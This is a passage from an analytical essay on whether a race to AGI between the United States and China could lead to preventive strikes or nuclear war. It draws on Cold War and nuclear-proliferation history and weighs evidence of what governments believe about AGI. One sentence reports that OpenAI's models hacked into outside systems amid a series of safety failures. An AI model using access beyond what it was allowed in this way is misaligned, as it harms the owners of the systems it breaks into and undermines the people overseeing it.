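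A state that is ahead might also attack before anyone has AGI. In September 2026, Jacob Stokes of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, published a report on how the United States could respond to Chinese progress in AI. *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes* (Wilkins, 2026) describes the report's call for the United States to start preparing. The news site Chinese Press (2026) reports in *“鲁莽至极”，美智库竟提议“军事打击”中国数据中心* that Stokes thinks the United States is months ahead but that China could make a surprise breakthrough, for example in robotics. The options range from diplomacy and espionage to cyberattacks and military strikes on data centres, including strikes before China has AGI. Stokes wants the Pentagon and the National Security Agency to start working out what intelligence would justify such action.

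Developpez.com's *Un ancien responsable de l'administration Obama* quotes Stokes's report as calling strikes the most dangerous option and the most likely to lead to war. William Hartung, an arms analyst at the Project On Government Oversight, told reporters that attacking data centres over what they might do in the future would be extremely reckless and could start a war between two nuclear powers. The think tank's report is not government policy, but it shows that people close to government can imagine the leading state striking first.

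### Why a state that is behind might wait

Mueller points out that China's leaders might have no interest in attacking American AI. They might be content to let the United States reach AGI first, copy the results, and trust that China would put the technology to better use. An attack would then damage the research China hoped to copy and give American companies a reason to improve their security. Delaney expects American security to be too weak to stop China from following technical progress inside US projects.

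A state that is behind in AI could steal the leading state's model instead of sabotaging its project, but this would no longer work if the leader's AI was improving so fast that a stolen copy was out of date within weeks. Running a stolen model also takes a great many chips, and China has fewer of them than the United States.

Chinese leaders may also doubt that the United States would gain much from advanced AI. Delaney notes that a larger share of influential people in China than in the United States appear sceptical that today's language models will scale up to superintelligence. Mueller writes that Beijing might doubt Washington's ability to control an AGI built by a private company. These doubts are a weak protection, because a convincing demonstration could soon dispel them.

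The target's nuclear weapons are a more durable deterrent. The American AI industry is large and spread out, and Mueller thinks that crippling it with missiles or bombs would take far more than a few low-casualty strikes. A small attack would achieve little, and one large enough to cripple the industry might bring nuclear retaliation. The same is broadly true of an attack on China, despite its smaller arsenal.

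Threatening to damage the attacker's own AI industry in return might not deter a state that was losing the AI race. Mueller compares such a state to a chess player who gladly gives up a rook to take the opponent's queen. To deter it, its rival would have to credibly threaten something worse than the loss of its data centres.

### Why it might attack anyway

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that the assumptions behind an American race to superintelligence are also reasons not to race. People who want to race assume that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this. If so, China and Russia would understand it too, and would see an American project as a threat to their survival. They might prefer the risks of attacking it to the certainty of losing their independence.

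Katzke and Futerman allow three exceptions: the rivals might not realise how important superintelligence is, the project might stay secret, or the rivals might believe they could win the race themselves. They think secrecy is unlikely for a project this large, and ignorance would contradict the assumption that governments understand the stakes. The third exception probably applies now, since a country that is months behind can still hope to win. It would no longer apply if one side pulled clearly ahead, which is another reason to expect the danger late in the race.

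Since a full-scale nuclear attack would be suicidal, Katzke and Futerman suggest that the lagging state might instead try a limited attack, using cyberweapons, conventional weapons or even tactical nuclear weapons, and hope to keep the war limited. They think having non-nuclear options might make an attack more likely, because a non-nuclear attack would seem less likely to provoke full-scale retaliation.

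Katzke and Futerman openly make a conditional argument. They assume the decisive advantage and the well-informed governments in order to criticise people who already believe in both. Burdette and Demelash ask how likely war is overall, which includes the chance that leaders believe neither. The two conclusions are compatible. In the earlier formula, Katzke and Futerman argue that A is high whenever B is, and Burdette and Demelash can accept some of that while thinking the product is small.

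They also expect attacks at different times. Katzke and Futerman's attacker has to act before superintelligence exists, because they assume it would be helpless afterwards. But AGI may come well before superintelligence, so the state that is behind could also attack in desperation after AGI arrives.

Rendall and colleagues acknowledge that destroying a rival's AI programme might not be feasible, and that it is unclear whether cyberattacks would be enough. They still think a government might risk nuclear war, as they say the United States did in the Cuban missile crisis of 1962.

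The Cuban missile crisis gives mixed support to the argument that a state might risk nuclear war to stop a rival from gaining a decisive advantage through AI. President Kennedy's defence secretary, Robert McNamara, told colleagues at the start of the crisis that he thought Soviet missiles in Cuba did not change the strategic balance at all, although the military chiefs disagreed. If McNamara was right, the United States risked nuclear war over much less than a decisive advantage, and leaders might risk more to stop a rival from gaining one. But the United States could see the missiles, whereas evidence of an AI breakthrough would be weaker, which would make a crisis harder to start. The United States could also surround Cuba with ships while the two sides bargained, and the Soviet Union could then remove the missiles in exchange for American concessions. An AI crisis might be harder to end,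 because a navy cannot blockade an algorithm and a government that agreed to give up a breakthrough would struggle to show that it had kept no copy.

### From sabotage to nuclear use

A war over AI would probably begin small. Mueller's list of possible targets includes laboratories, chip factories, power lines, the models themselves, researchers and investors. An attacker could corrupt a training run, damage an electrical transformer or threaten a scientist's family.

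Sabotage attracts governments because it is cheap and deniable. Mueller observes that threats do little to deter an attacker who expects to stay hidden, and that below some level of damage a nuclear response is out of the question, though nobody knows exactly where that level lies. Secrecy also helps contain the conflict, because a victim that is unsure who was responsible can choose not to respond, and its leaders face no public demand for revenge if the public never finds out. The main pressure to escalate comes from disappointing results. Attacks small enough to hide usually have small effects, so a government whose rival has pulled further ahead despite a year of sabotage has to give up or do something bigger.

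An open strike on data centres is a much larger step. Mueller thinks no state could bomb American AI facilities anonymously, so the attacker would have to expect retaliation. Iran did bomb Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain in March 2026, but neither host country has nuclear weapons. An attacker also could not be sure that a strike would work, because copies of the model could survive elsewhere and a rival that lost half its computing power could continue at a slower pace.

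After a strike, the attacker would have some reason to stop, because it would have achieved its aim, but the victim would have more reason to continue. Its government would be under pressure to punish an attack on its territory, and damaging the attacker's weaker AI industry in return would do less harm than the victim had suffered. The strike might also have hit more than data centres. To reach those deep inside China, American aircraft would probably have to attack radars and air defences first, and Chinese commanders could not be sure that the attack would end there.

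Still, strikes between nuclear powers do not always lead to a long war. In May 2025, India and Pakistan fired missiles at each other's air bases and stopped fighting after four days. Neither thought the other was about to gain permanent dominance, so the example is only partly reassuring about a conflict over AI.

AI could make states more or less willing to go to war. Rendall and colleagues worry that secret cyberattacks would leave one side unaware that its forces were compromised, so both sides would go to war expecting to win. James Fearon, in the RAND collection, thinks the fear of hidden intrusions could slightly discourage war, because commanders who don't trust their own systems will hesitate to start complex operations. Fearon's argument works only if both sides are aware of the danger and about equally exposed to it.

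In a conventional war, confusion would create some of the pressure to use nuclear weapons. China's DF-26 missile can carry either a conventional or a nuclear warhead, so an American attack on conventional launchers might destroy nuclear ones. A side that was losing might also use one or two nuclear weapons to frighten its opponent into stopping. China's policy is never to use nuclear weapons first, though Katzke and Futerman note that its recent build-up has cast some doubt on this. The likelihood of nuclear retaliation would discourage leaders from using nuclear weapons, and it would get harder to ignore as the decision got closer. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* emphasises that people would make the final choice. Leaders who had accepted a small risk of nuclear war when they approved an act of sabotage might well refuse to start one when they had to give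 the order.

The earlier examples assumed that a conventional strike had a 20 percent chance of leading to nuclear war and an act of sabotage had a 2 percent chance. The table shows one set of steps that would produce those figures, along with a less pessimistic version.

| Stage reached | Chance of moving to the next stage | Chance of nuclear war, if 40% of conventional wars turn nuclear | The same, if 13% do |
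|---|---|---|---|
| Covert sabotage | 10% | 2% | 0.7% |
| Strike on data centres | 50% | 20% | 6.5% |
| Conventional war | 40% or 13% | 40% | 13% |

The 13 percent figure is based on the survey of experts by Williams and colleagues. The experts' median estimates imply that a Chinese invasion of Taiwan would raise the chance of a nuclear catastrophe by 2045 by about 6.5 percentage points. If the United States fought in half of such invasions, and all the added risk came from those wars, about 13 percent of the wars would end in nuclear catastrophe. Using this figure lowers the higher estimate of the extra hazard in the approach window from 2.5 to 0.8 points a year.

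This check is rough because the survey counted only nuclear wars that killed more than 10 million people, which leaves out a war that stopped after one or two weapons. A government willing to bomb a nuclear power's data centres may also be more willing than most to escalate. Even so, 40 percent looks too high, and so does any estimate of the peak that depends on it.

### Taiwan

A conflict over AI might begin in the middle of this sequence, with a war over something else. Taiwan is the most likely place. China claims the island, the United States has long supplied it with weapons, and both countries' armed forces plan for a war there. Rendall and colleagues note that Taiwan also produces a large share of the world's advanced chips, and expect an AI race to make a crisis over the island more likely to escalate to war.

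Since 2022, the United States has restricted sales to China of the most advanced chips and the machines that make them. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* argues that this aggressive approach risks causing a conflict between the two countries. It could do so partly by changing what each side would lose if an invasion or blockade stopped Taiwan's chip factories. The United States would lose its main source of advanced AI chips, while China would lose less because the controls already deny it most of them. The United States also has more reason to defend the island.

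Stopping the factories would slow American AI only gradually, however, because chips already in American data centres would keep working. If American computing power would otherwise double every year, a complete halt to new chips would leave the United States with half of what it would have had after one year, and a quarter after two. That might appeal to a Chinese government that thought AGI was five years away, but it would be little use to one that expected AGI within months. China would also suffer from the war, from sanctions and from the loss of the many ordinary chips it buys from Taiwan. So AI could add to Beijing's reasons for an invasion, but it is unlikely to be the main one.

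Once a war had begun, both sides might attack AI targets, whatever the war's cause. Mueller expects that either country might threaten or strike the other's AI industry to force concessions or to weaken its economy and armed forces. Leaders who would never have bombed a data centre in peacetime might do so when it meant only adding a target to a war they were already fighting. Fearon suggests that AI-assisted targeting could help China disable American forces in the western Pacific at the start of an attack. However, he notes that Chinese missiles already threaten those forces, and he guesses that AGI would favour defenders once both sides had it.

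A war over Taiwan could start for reasons other than the AI race. China's claim to the island is decades older than the race, and an invasion could follow from a Taiwanese election, a change in the military balance or a Chinese leader's ambition. Commentators might still call it an AI war, because it would threaten the chip supply and missiles might hit data centres within days. Suppose the AI race raised the chance of an invasion by 2030 from 25 percent, the experts' median, to 30 percent. If an invasion then happened, there would be a one in six chance that the race had caused it.

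A war over AI could also be mistaken for one over Taiwan's status. If China invaded because it feared American AI, its government would probably still talk about national reunification, which is a more popular cause. The timing and targets would be better evidence of its motive. An invasion soon after an American breakthrough, with early attacks on data centres or chip factories, would suggest that the motive was AI. If the invasion instead followed a declaration of independence in Taipei, and Chinese forces took care to capture the factories intact, the cause was more likely to be the dispute over Taiwan's status.

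## What happened when states approached the atomic bomb

Since 1945, several governments have considered attacking a rival before it could build an atomic bomb. They expected the bomb to shift power towards the rival, and the same motive might drive an attack over AGI. If the claim about AGI describes a general pattern, danger should have risen as each rival approached its first bomb and fallen once the rival had it.

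### The American monopoly

The United States was the only nuclear power until the Soviet Union tested a bomb on 29 August 1949. Some American officers wanted to use the monopoly while it lasted. *Planning for Preventive War, 1945–1950* (Gentile, 2000) describes how General Orvil Anderson, the main author of an official report on the bombing of Japan, argued that an enemy commits an act of war merely by building a force intended to destroy America. In 1947, the board that evaluated the atomic tests at Bikini advised the country to be prepared to attack before an enemy could do it serious damage. The Joint Chiefs of Staff sent the board's report to President Truman with the passages on striking first in brackets, because they thought the choice was political. Truman rejected preventive war, and later wrote that "You don't 'prevent' anything by war except peace."

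*Historical Trends on Preemption*, a study in the Pentagon's archive of released documents, describes Americans' moral aversion to starting a war as probably the most important reason for this restraint. There were practical reasons too. A 1949 study for the Joint Chiefs found that atomic attacks on 70 Soviet cities would destroy 30 to 40 percent of Soviet industry without breaking the public's will to fight, and American planners expected the Soviet army to overrun much of Western Europe. The monopoly also gave the United States less leverage than its supporters had hoped. Stalin blockaded West Berlin for almost a year, beginning in 1948.

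Americans continued to argue about preventive war after the Soviet test. In 1950, TIME's *Background For War* set out the case for attacking soon: American superiority would never be greater, and the Soviet Union might before long have a couple of hundred bombs, enough to destroy the centres of American industry. That August, the navy secretary, Francis Matthews, publicly called for a willingness to go as far as "instituting a war to compel cooperation for peace". After Anderson recommended preventive war in an interview, the Air Force removed him from his post. In 1953, President Eisenhower privately wondered whether duty to future generations might require the United States to start a war at the best available moment, but his administration ruled out preventive war the following year. The historian Marc Trachtenberg, whose work H-Diplo/ISSF reviewed, argues that the impulse towards preventive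 war was much stronger during the Cold War than many scholars think.

These officials worried less about the first Soviet bomb than about an arsenal large enough to cripple the United States. The temptation to attack therefore lasted for several years after the test. For the same reason, a rival's AGI could remain a target after it arrives.

### China's bomb

President Kennedy thought a Chinese nuclear test was likely to be the worst event of the 1960s. *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"* (Burr and Richelson, 2000) uses declassified documents to show that his administration took steps toward stopping China's nuclear program. Kennedy mused about sending an anonymous aircraft to destroy China's few nuclear sites. Officials drew up plans for air attacks, discussed a commando raid with the government of Taiwan, and asked for Soviet help, which Nikita Khrushchev refused.

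Robert Johnson, a State Department official, argued against attacking. In studies in 1963 and 1964, he concluded that a few Chinese bombs would not change the balance of power in East Asia. Destroying the known sites would take large bomber raids deep inside China, which Beijing or Moscow might mistake for the start of a much bigger war. On 15 September 1964, President Lyndon Johnson's senior advisers decided it would be better to let China test than to take "unprovoked unilateral U.S. military action", and the president agreed. An election was weeks away, and he was campaigning as the candidate of peace. China tested its bomb on 16 October.

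American intelligence was wrong about when China would have a bomb and what fuel it would use. The bomb used enriched uranium from a plant at Lanzhou, which had been producing suitable material since January 1964. Analysts thought the plant was behind schedule and assumed that China would use plutonium, which it would not have enough of before 1965. A raid aimed mainly at the suspected plutonium reactor might have left the Lanzhou plant intact. These were large industrial plants that the United States had photographed from the air, and such plants are much easier to study than an AI laboratory's software.

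Five years later, China had a small arsenal and the Soviet Union was threatening to destroy it. The crisis began on 2 March 1969, when Chinese troops ambushed Soviet border guards on Zhenbao, a disputed river island. According to *The Sino-Soviet Border Conflict* (Gerson, 2010), China wanted to deter Soviet aggression, but Moscow saw the ambush itself as aggression. Over the next few months, Soviet officials offered talks while hinting that they might attack China's nuclear sites.

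Beijing dismissed these threats until late August, when the director of the CIA told reporters that Moscow had been asking foreign governments how they would react to such an attack. *The Sino-Soviet Border Conflict, 1969* (Burr 2001) documents one case in which a KGB officer asked an American diplomat this question. The State Department estimated the chance of a strike at less than fifty-fifty. Henry Kissinger, the president's national security adviser, took the approach more seriously because he thought the Soviets would not ask such a question lightly.

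The threats led China to negotiate, but they also frightened its leaders more than Moscow had probably intended. Mao Zedong and others feared that the talks were cover for a surprise nuclear attack. They left Beijing, and on 18 October China put its nuclear forces on full alert, which Gerson says is the only time it has done so. The 1969 crisis is especially relevant to AI because the target already had nuclear weapons. However, the quarrel arose from a border dispute and hostility between the two governments, and Gerson finds little sign that nuclear weapons influenced China's decision to start the fighting.

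### Iraq, Syria and Iran

Israel has carried out the best-known attacks on nuclear programmes. In June 1981, its aircraft destroyed Osiraq, a French-built reactor near Baghdad, because Prime Minister Menachem Begin feared that Saddam Hussein would soon have several bombs. In September 2007, Israel destroyed a reactor in Syria before it started operating. Prime Minister Ehud Olmert had first asked President George W. Bush to bomb it. Bush thought the operation would be militarily simple, but refused because an unannounced attack on a sovereign country would cause "severe blowback".

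Neither the raid on Iraq's Osiraq reactor nor the raid on Syria started a war. Fuhrmann, in *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs*, points out that Iraq and Syria each had one critical site and that neither was about to build a weapon. The Osiraq raid did not permanently end Iraq's programme. When the United States bombed Iraq in 1991, some nuclear plants escaped damage partly because the Americans did not know they existed. Harvard's Belfer Center warns that strikes can drive a programme underground and leave outsiders with a false sense of security.

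Iran was a much harder target. Murphy (2026), in *Explainer-The status of Iran's uranium enrichment programme*, reports that Israel attacked Iran's nuclear sites on 13 June 2025 and the United States soon joined. In 12 days, they destroyed or badly damaged all three enrichment plants then known to be operating. They said Iran was getting too close to being able to make a bomb. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear watchdog, had no credible indication of a coordinated weapons programme, but estimated that Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to up to 60 percent. That would be enough for ten bombs if enriched further.

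A longer war between the United States and Iran began at the end of February 2026. AP's *US–Iran nuclear timeline* records a fragile ceasefire and, by June, an interim agreement to reopen the Strait of Hormuz, but the two countries have not made peace. Mediated talks ended in early November with new proposals but no breakthrough, according to Reuters' *Iran says contacts over ending war continue after talks finish* (2026). President Trump then called renewed American attacks "highly unlikely" if Iran made progress, according to Salem's *US and Iran are quietly negotiating as Middle East remains on edge* (2026).

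The bombing damaged Iran's nuclear programme but made it harder to monitor. Before June 2025, the IAEA had access to all of Iran's declared nuclear sites. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026) reports that Iran has since kept inspectors out of the bombed sites, and that on 19 November Western governments accused it of "stonewalling". According to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026), inspectors have also never seen another plant, at Isfahan, which Iran declared last year. Strikes on AI laboratories could likewise leave the attacker less able to tell how much of the rival's lead had survived.

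### Which states attack, and whom

*Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (Fuhrmann and Kreps, 2010) provides the main statistical evidence. Fuhrmann and Kreps collected the known cases between 1941 and 2000 in which a state attacked another's nuclear facilities or seriously considered it, and tested which conditions made this more likely. They found three: earlier violent conflict between the two states, a highly autocratic government in the state seeking the bomb, and opposed foreign-policy interests. Fox and colleagues reran the analysis in 2020 with the original data and code, and got the same result for violent conflict. Their rerun confirms that calculation, but not the judgements about which plans counted as serious.

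An American decision about attacking Chinese AI would meet all three conditions, because the two countries fought each other in Korea, their interests diverge, and China is autocratic. A Chinese decision about attacking American AI would meet only the first two, because the United States is a democracy. The historical pattern therefore gives some reason to expect Washington to consider an attack sooner than Beijing would.

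*Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (Fuhrmann and Kreps 2009), an earlier version of the study, found that neither the prospect of military retaliation nor that of international condemnation deterred attackers. The study covers attacks on states without nuclear weapons, so it provides little evidence about nuclear retaliation. Fuhrmann notes, however, that the expected consequences of an attack helped dissuade the United States from bombing China in 1964 and North Korea in 1994, and that India called off a raid on Pakistan's enrichment plant in the 1980s partly because it feared condemnation.

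Iran provides a later test. In *Military Strikes against Iran's Nuclear Facilities*, Fuhrmann and Kreps (2012) thought an attack less likely than news coverage suggested. Their most important reason was that neither Israel nor the United States had fought an open war with Iran. They also thought bombing was unlikely to work, since Iran's facilities were scattered, some might be secret, and its scientists could rebuild. The first condition changed when Israel and Iran attacked each other directly in April and October 2024, and Israel bombed the nuclear sites in June 2025.

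Attacks on nuclear programs have almost always targeted states without nuclear weapons. Fuhrmann counts more than a dozen attacks on nuclear facilities or materials in such states since 1941, in a survey that stops before the attacks on Iran. The survey includes only one attack on a nuclear-armed state, in 1991, when Iraq fired missiles at Israel's Dimona reactor during a war already under way and missed. Other governments considered attacking a nuclear-armed rival but didn't do it. The Soviet Union threatened China, some American officials wanted to attack the Soviet Union in the 1950s, and Libya looked for partners to bomb Dimona in 1981.

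Scientists have been easier targets. Researchers at Georgia Tech find that at least four countries have captured, threatened, injured or killed people working on nine national nuclear programmes. A government afraid to bomb a nuclear-armed state's data centres might still consider kidnapping or killing a few of that state's leading AI researchers.

### The gravest crises came later

The most dangerous crises between nuclear rivals happened after both sides had the bomb. If preventive attacks had been the main danger, the risk of nuclear war would have peaked earlier, before the second side got it.

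| Crisis | Years since the later state's first test | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| Berlin, 1961 | 12 | American and Soviet tanks faced each other at a border crossing |
| Cuba, 1962 | 13 | The United States considered bombing Soviet missiles and invading |
| Sino-Soviet border, 1969 | 5 | The Soviet Union threatened China's nuclear sites |
| War scare, 1983 | 34 | Soviet officials feared that a NATO exercise might hide an attack |
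| Kargil, 1999 | 1 | Pakistani troops seized positions on India's side of the line in Kashmir |

The Cuban missile crisis looks somewhat like an AI race, even though both countries already had the bomb. The Soviet Union was far behind in long-range missiles in 1962, and Khrushchev could narrow the gap quickly by secretly placing shorter-range ones in Cuba, which he hoped to reveal once they were ready. An American spy plane photographed the sites on 14 October, and several of Kennedy's advisers wanted to bomb them before the missiles could be used. Such a strike would have been an attack on a nuclear power's weapons to stop a sudden shift in the nuclear balance.

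Kennedy chose a naval blockade. An invasion would have been more dangerous than the Americans knew, because Soviet troops in Cuba already had short-range nuclear weapons to use against one. On 27 October, a Soviet missile shot down an American plane over the island. The same day, American ships dropped warning charges on a Soviet submarine carrying a nuclear torpedo. Its crew did not know whether war had begun. The next day, Khrushchev agreed to withdraw the missiles. Kennedy later estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would have gone to war at between one in three and one in two.

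Four of the five crises fit the idea that the most dangerous years come after both sides have nuclear weapons but before their forces are secure and they have settled how to behave. In 1962, the Soviet Union had only a few dozen missiles that could reach the United States, and many of them were slow to prepare for launch. The crisis led Washington and Moscow to open a direct line the following year. China's arsenal was rudimentary in 1969, and India and Pakistan had tested their weapons only a year before Kargil. Gerson thinks new nuclear states go through a "learning period" in which they are unsure how much protection their weapons give them.

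The 1983 scare does not fit this pattern, because both superpowers had had secure forces for years and had signed several arms-control agreements. Relations were bad, and that September a Soviet warning system falsely reported American missiles. The officer on duty judged the report a false alarm. Historians still disagree about how seriously Soviet leaders took a NATO exercise that November, but secure arsenals clearly had not removed the fear of a surprise attack.

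A rough count supports the idea that the early years of a nuclear rivalry are dangerous. For the three pairs of rivals in the table, the first 15 years after both sides were armed add up to 45 years. Four of the table's five crises happened in those years, or one every 11 years. The pairs' later years as nuclear rivals add up to 122, counting Russia as the Soviet Union's successor, and include only one crisis from the table. Adding the American nuclear alert during the 1973 Middle East war and the fighting between India and Pakistan in 2025 would raise the later rate to one every 41 years. The result depends heavily on where the early years end. Counting only the table's crises, the early rate is eleven times the later rate with a 15-year cutoff, but three times with a ten-year cutoff.

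A lower rate also does not prove that governments had learned to live with nuclear weapons. The Berlin Wall, for example, may also have lowered it by reducing the flow of refugees that had made the city so contentious. Still, Paul Bracken of Yale expects governments to have to learn again. In *An AI-Driven Second Nuclear Age* (2026), he argues that AI will help armed forces track submarines and mobile missiles, and that the next 15 years will become more dangerous as those forces discover the risks. His argument concerns military AI in general rather than AGI. It suggests that the conditions of 1962 could return when armed forces acquire new capabilities, which might be years after leaders first feared a rival's progress.

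### Where the comparison fails

Five crises among three pairs of states are too few to give a reliable rate, and one country, Israel, carried out both of the peacetime raids that Fuhrmann and Kreps had counted by 2012. Its leaders' memories of genocide and of wars with their neighbours may have made them unusually willing to attack.

A more important difference is that the United States and China can already destroy each other's cities. American planners in 1946 and Israeli planners in 1981 did not have to fear nuclear retaliation from their targets, so attacking a rival's AI would be less tempting than those cases suggest. The Soviet decision in 1969 is a closer match, although China's arsenal was far weaker then than it is now.

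AI has many more civilian uses than nuclear technology. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, note that nuclear technology serves a narrow range of purposes, while military and civilian AI systems are often identical. Bombing a large data centre to stop a military project might also shut down hospitals and banks. That would give states another reason not to attack, but civilian status has not protected nuclear sites. Osiraq was officially a civilian reactor under international inspection when Israel bombed it, and Iraq repeatedly bombed Iran's unfinished power station at Bushehr in the 1980s.

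A nuclear test also gives rivals a clear signal. American aircraft detected radioactive material from the first Soviet test within days, and Truman announced the test less than a month later. Nothing comparable would prove that a state had reached AGI. Its rivals might attack too early, as China's rivals could have done in 1964, or believe they could still prevent AGI after the state had already reached it.

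The bomb also protected weaker nuclear states in a way that AGI may not. Once a state could destroy a few of its rival's cities, attacking it was dangerous even for a rival with a much larger arsenal. The second country to build AGI might gain no such protection, because the first could keep improving its own systems and stay ahead. Nuclear history is therefore only weak evidence that the danger would fall once both sides have AGI.

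## Whether governments treat AGI as a decisive prize

Leaders would run a large risk of nuclear war over AI only if they expected to lose something that mattered about as much as survival. In the formula for extra hazard, B represents this belief as the chance that leaders think a rival is close to a decisive lead. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, describe the expectation that would drive an all-out race, which is that the first state to reach AGI would gain an overwhelming and lasting advantage over its rivals. Some politicians talk as if they share this expectation, but their statements are weak evidence of what they believe, because a president may promise to win the AI race simply to please voters and investors.

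### What a government would do if it believed this

A government that expected AGI to decide its future would probably make sacrifices to get it first. It might take control of the leading laboratories, forbid their researchers to publish, and spend public money on a wartime scale. It would try to deny its rivals chips, and it might put its armed forces on alert if a rival seemed close to building AGI.

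The United States did much of this for the atomic bomb. Its physicists stopped publishing work on nuclear fission. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that Western journals no longer carried papers on the subject, concluded that the Americans were probably building a bomb, and wrote to warn Stalin.

Spending is a less reliable sign. According to Lawfare, a website on law and national security, the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme each cost about 0.4 percent of American GDP a year, equivalent to some $100 billion today. Yet nobody thought that landing on the Moon would let the United States impose its will on other countries.

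How much an act reveals depends on whether the government might have done it anyway:

odds of belief after the act = odds before × (chance of the act if leaders hold the belief ÷ chance if they don't)

Suppose an observer initially thinks there is a 10 percent chance that a government's leaders see AGI as a decisive prize. The chances in the table are invented, but they show why some acts deserve much more attention than others.

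| What the government does | Chance if leaders hold the belief | Chance if they don't | Observer's new estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promises to win the AI race | 95% | 80% | 12% |
| Restricts chip sales to its rival | 90% | 60% | 14% |
| Takes over a leading laboratory | 50% | 2% | 74% |
| Leaves every laboratory in private hands | 50% | 98% | 5% |

A government may believe AGI is a decisive prize and still fail this test, because it can act in secret or be slow to act on what it believes. Albert Einstein signed a letter in August 1939 warning President Roosevelt about atomic bombs, but the first government grant that followed was for $6,000, and the army did not take charge of the project until 1942. The US government also has less need to spend on AI than it had to spend on the bomb, because private companies already spend more than $100 billion a year on data centres. The lack of a public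 programme is therefore weaker evidence of disbelief in the United States than in a country without such companies.

### American plans and promises

In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, made the clearest official call for a race when it recommended "a Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI, as Rendall and colleagues recount. Congress has not created one. The nearest thing is the Genesis Mission, which President Trump launched in November 2025 with an order comparing its urgency to the Manhattan Project's. It aims to speed up scientific research by giving AI access to the national laboratories' data and computers, and private companies are still the ones trying to build AGI.

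The administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 is titled *Winning the Race*. Most of it concerns removing regulations, building data centres faster and selling American AI abroad. Officials might favour these policies as the quickest way to reach AGI, if they thought it decisive, or only for economic growth, so the plan is poor evidence of either view.

In June 2026, Trump signed an executive order on advanced AI and cybersecurity. According to the Congressional Research Service, it expands voluntary oversight of advanced models on national security grounds but does not require licences or approval before release. Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026) reports that the government now asks for access to advanced models a month before their release, down from 90 days in an earlier draft. The order itself, the White House's *Promoting Advanced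 Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, rejects "overly burdensome regulation" and acknowledges that advanced AI raises new national security questions. If the administration thought the next model might settle the balance of power, it would hardly have given up two months of advance access to please business.

Trump had a more dramatic occasion to take control in September, after OpenAI's models had hacked into outside systems and the industry had been through its most alarming series of safety failures. He instead asked the companies to police themselves. On 29 September, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page pact that Trump called "morally binding". *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that the companies agreed to four layers of controls and auditing, including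 outside evaluators and oversight by independent boards. The pact leaves open the possibility of future laws. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it only "a start", while David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, presented it as proof that the companies were accepting responsibility.

The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) adds that Trump planned a ten-person board to oversee AI safety. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that on the same day the vice president praised the policy of working with AI companies instead of regulating them. In October, Trump announced a task force called the Super Intelligence Force and chose the director of national intelligence to lead it, which suggests that the White House sees AI partly as a security matter. But the deadlines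 that Reuters reported in December were for companies to set up safety teams and hire outside auditors, which involves far less government control than running a laboratory would.

Basu describes a leaked prospectus in which Anthropic set out a path to a value of more than $2 trillion and warned investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". The company sold shares to the public in November. Private ownership doesn't prove that officials think AGI is harmless or far away, since governments also let private firms make fighter jets and missiles. But governments buy those weapons and decide who else may have them, whereas Anthropic and OpenAI sell their models to almost anyone.

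### "Super Intelligence" as an official term

Also on 29 September, Trump ordered federal agencies to replace the term "AI" with "Super Intelligence" in official usage. Researchers use that term only for AI far beyond human ability, but the administration applies it to any AI, including the tool that helps visitors find federal services on America.gov.

This makes the phrase nearly useless as evidence of what officials believe. Its use in federal documents would rise suddenly after September 2026 even if no official had changed their mind. Foreign analysts could also mistake the rise for a change in belief, with worse consequences. A Chinese official might read that the Pentagon was buying "Super Intelligence" and not realize that the purchase was a program for scheduling truck repairs.

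Trump's other statements are more informative but mixed. He has written "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" and says that AI will eclipse the Industrial Revolution, which amounts to believing in transformative AI. But the Associated Press reported that on 14 September he called the fear that AI might destroy humanity a hoax. In early November he told reporters that he did not mind guardrails if they didn't leave the United States far behind China, and on 19 November he told foreign leaders that his government opposed robust regulation.

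Most of these remarks concern whether AI might escape control and how far the government should regulate it. A leader's views on how dangerous AI is don't determine whether he thinks the first country to build AGI would dominate the others. Trump's concern about falling behind China is more relevant to that question, and it has been fairly consistent. But he also insists that the United States is ahead of China and will stay ahead. If he believes that, he has little reason to think a rival is close to a decisive lead.

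### Selling chips to a rival

The restrictions on selling advanced chips to China fit a belief in a decisive prize better than any other American policy. They cost American companies a lot of money and are meant to slow a rival down. When the Biden administration was preparing them in 2022, national security adviser Jake Sullivan said the United States had to keep "as large of a lead as possible" in such technologies. But a government might want that lead for ordinary military reasons, such as better drones and codebreaking.

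Later decisions fit the belief less well. In December 2025, Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers if the US government received 25 percent of the revenue. Rendall and colleagues see the repeated loosening of export controls as a sign that Washington has not consistently acted as if it were in a race. Supporters of the sales argue that they keep Chinese companies dependent on American technology. That aim would be sensible in a commercial contest lasting decades, but it would make little sense to officials who expected a permanent winner within a few years, because the chips would help China during the only years that mattered.

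Washington has since tightened its controls. Chinese companies had been getting around them by renting Nvidia's chips in other countries, and a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires a licence for advanced chips in data centres that supply Chinese companies with significant computing power. The new rule is a reason to think it slightly more likely that the American government sees AGI as a decisive prize. But four years of tightening, loosening and tightening again look more like an unresolved argument inside the government than a settled view.

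### China's emphasis on using AI

China's main AI plan, the "AI Plus" initiative, focuses on adoption. The State Council announced it in August 2025 to spread AI through science, industry, public services and daily life. The plan aims for smart devices and AI agents to exceed 70 percent penetration by 2027 and 90 percent by 2030, but it sets no date for AGI.

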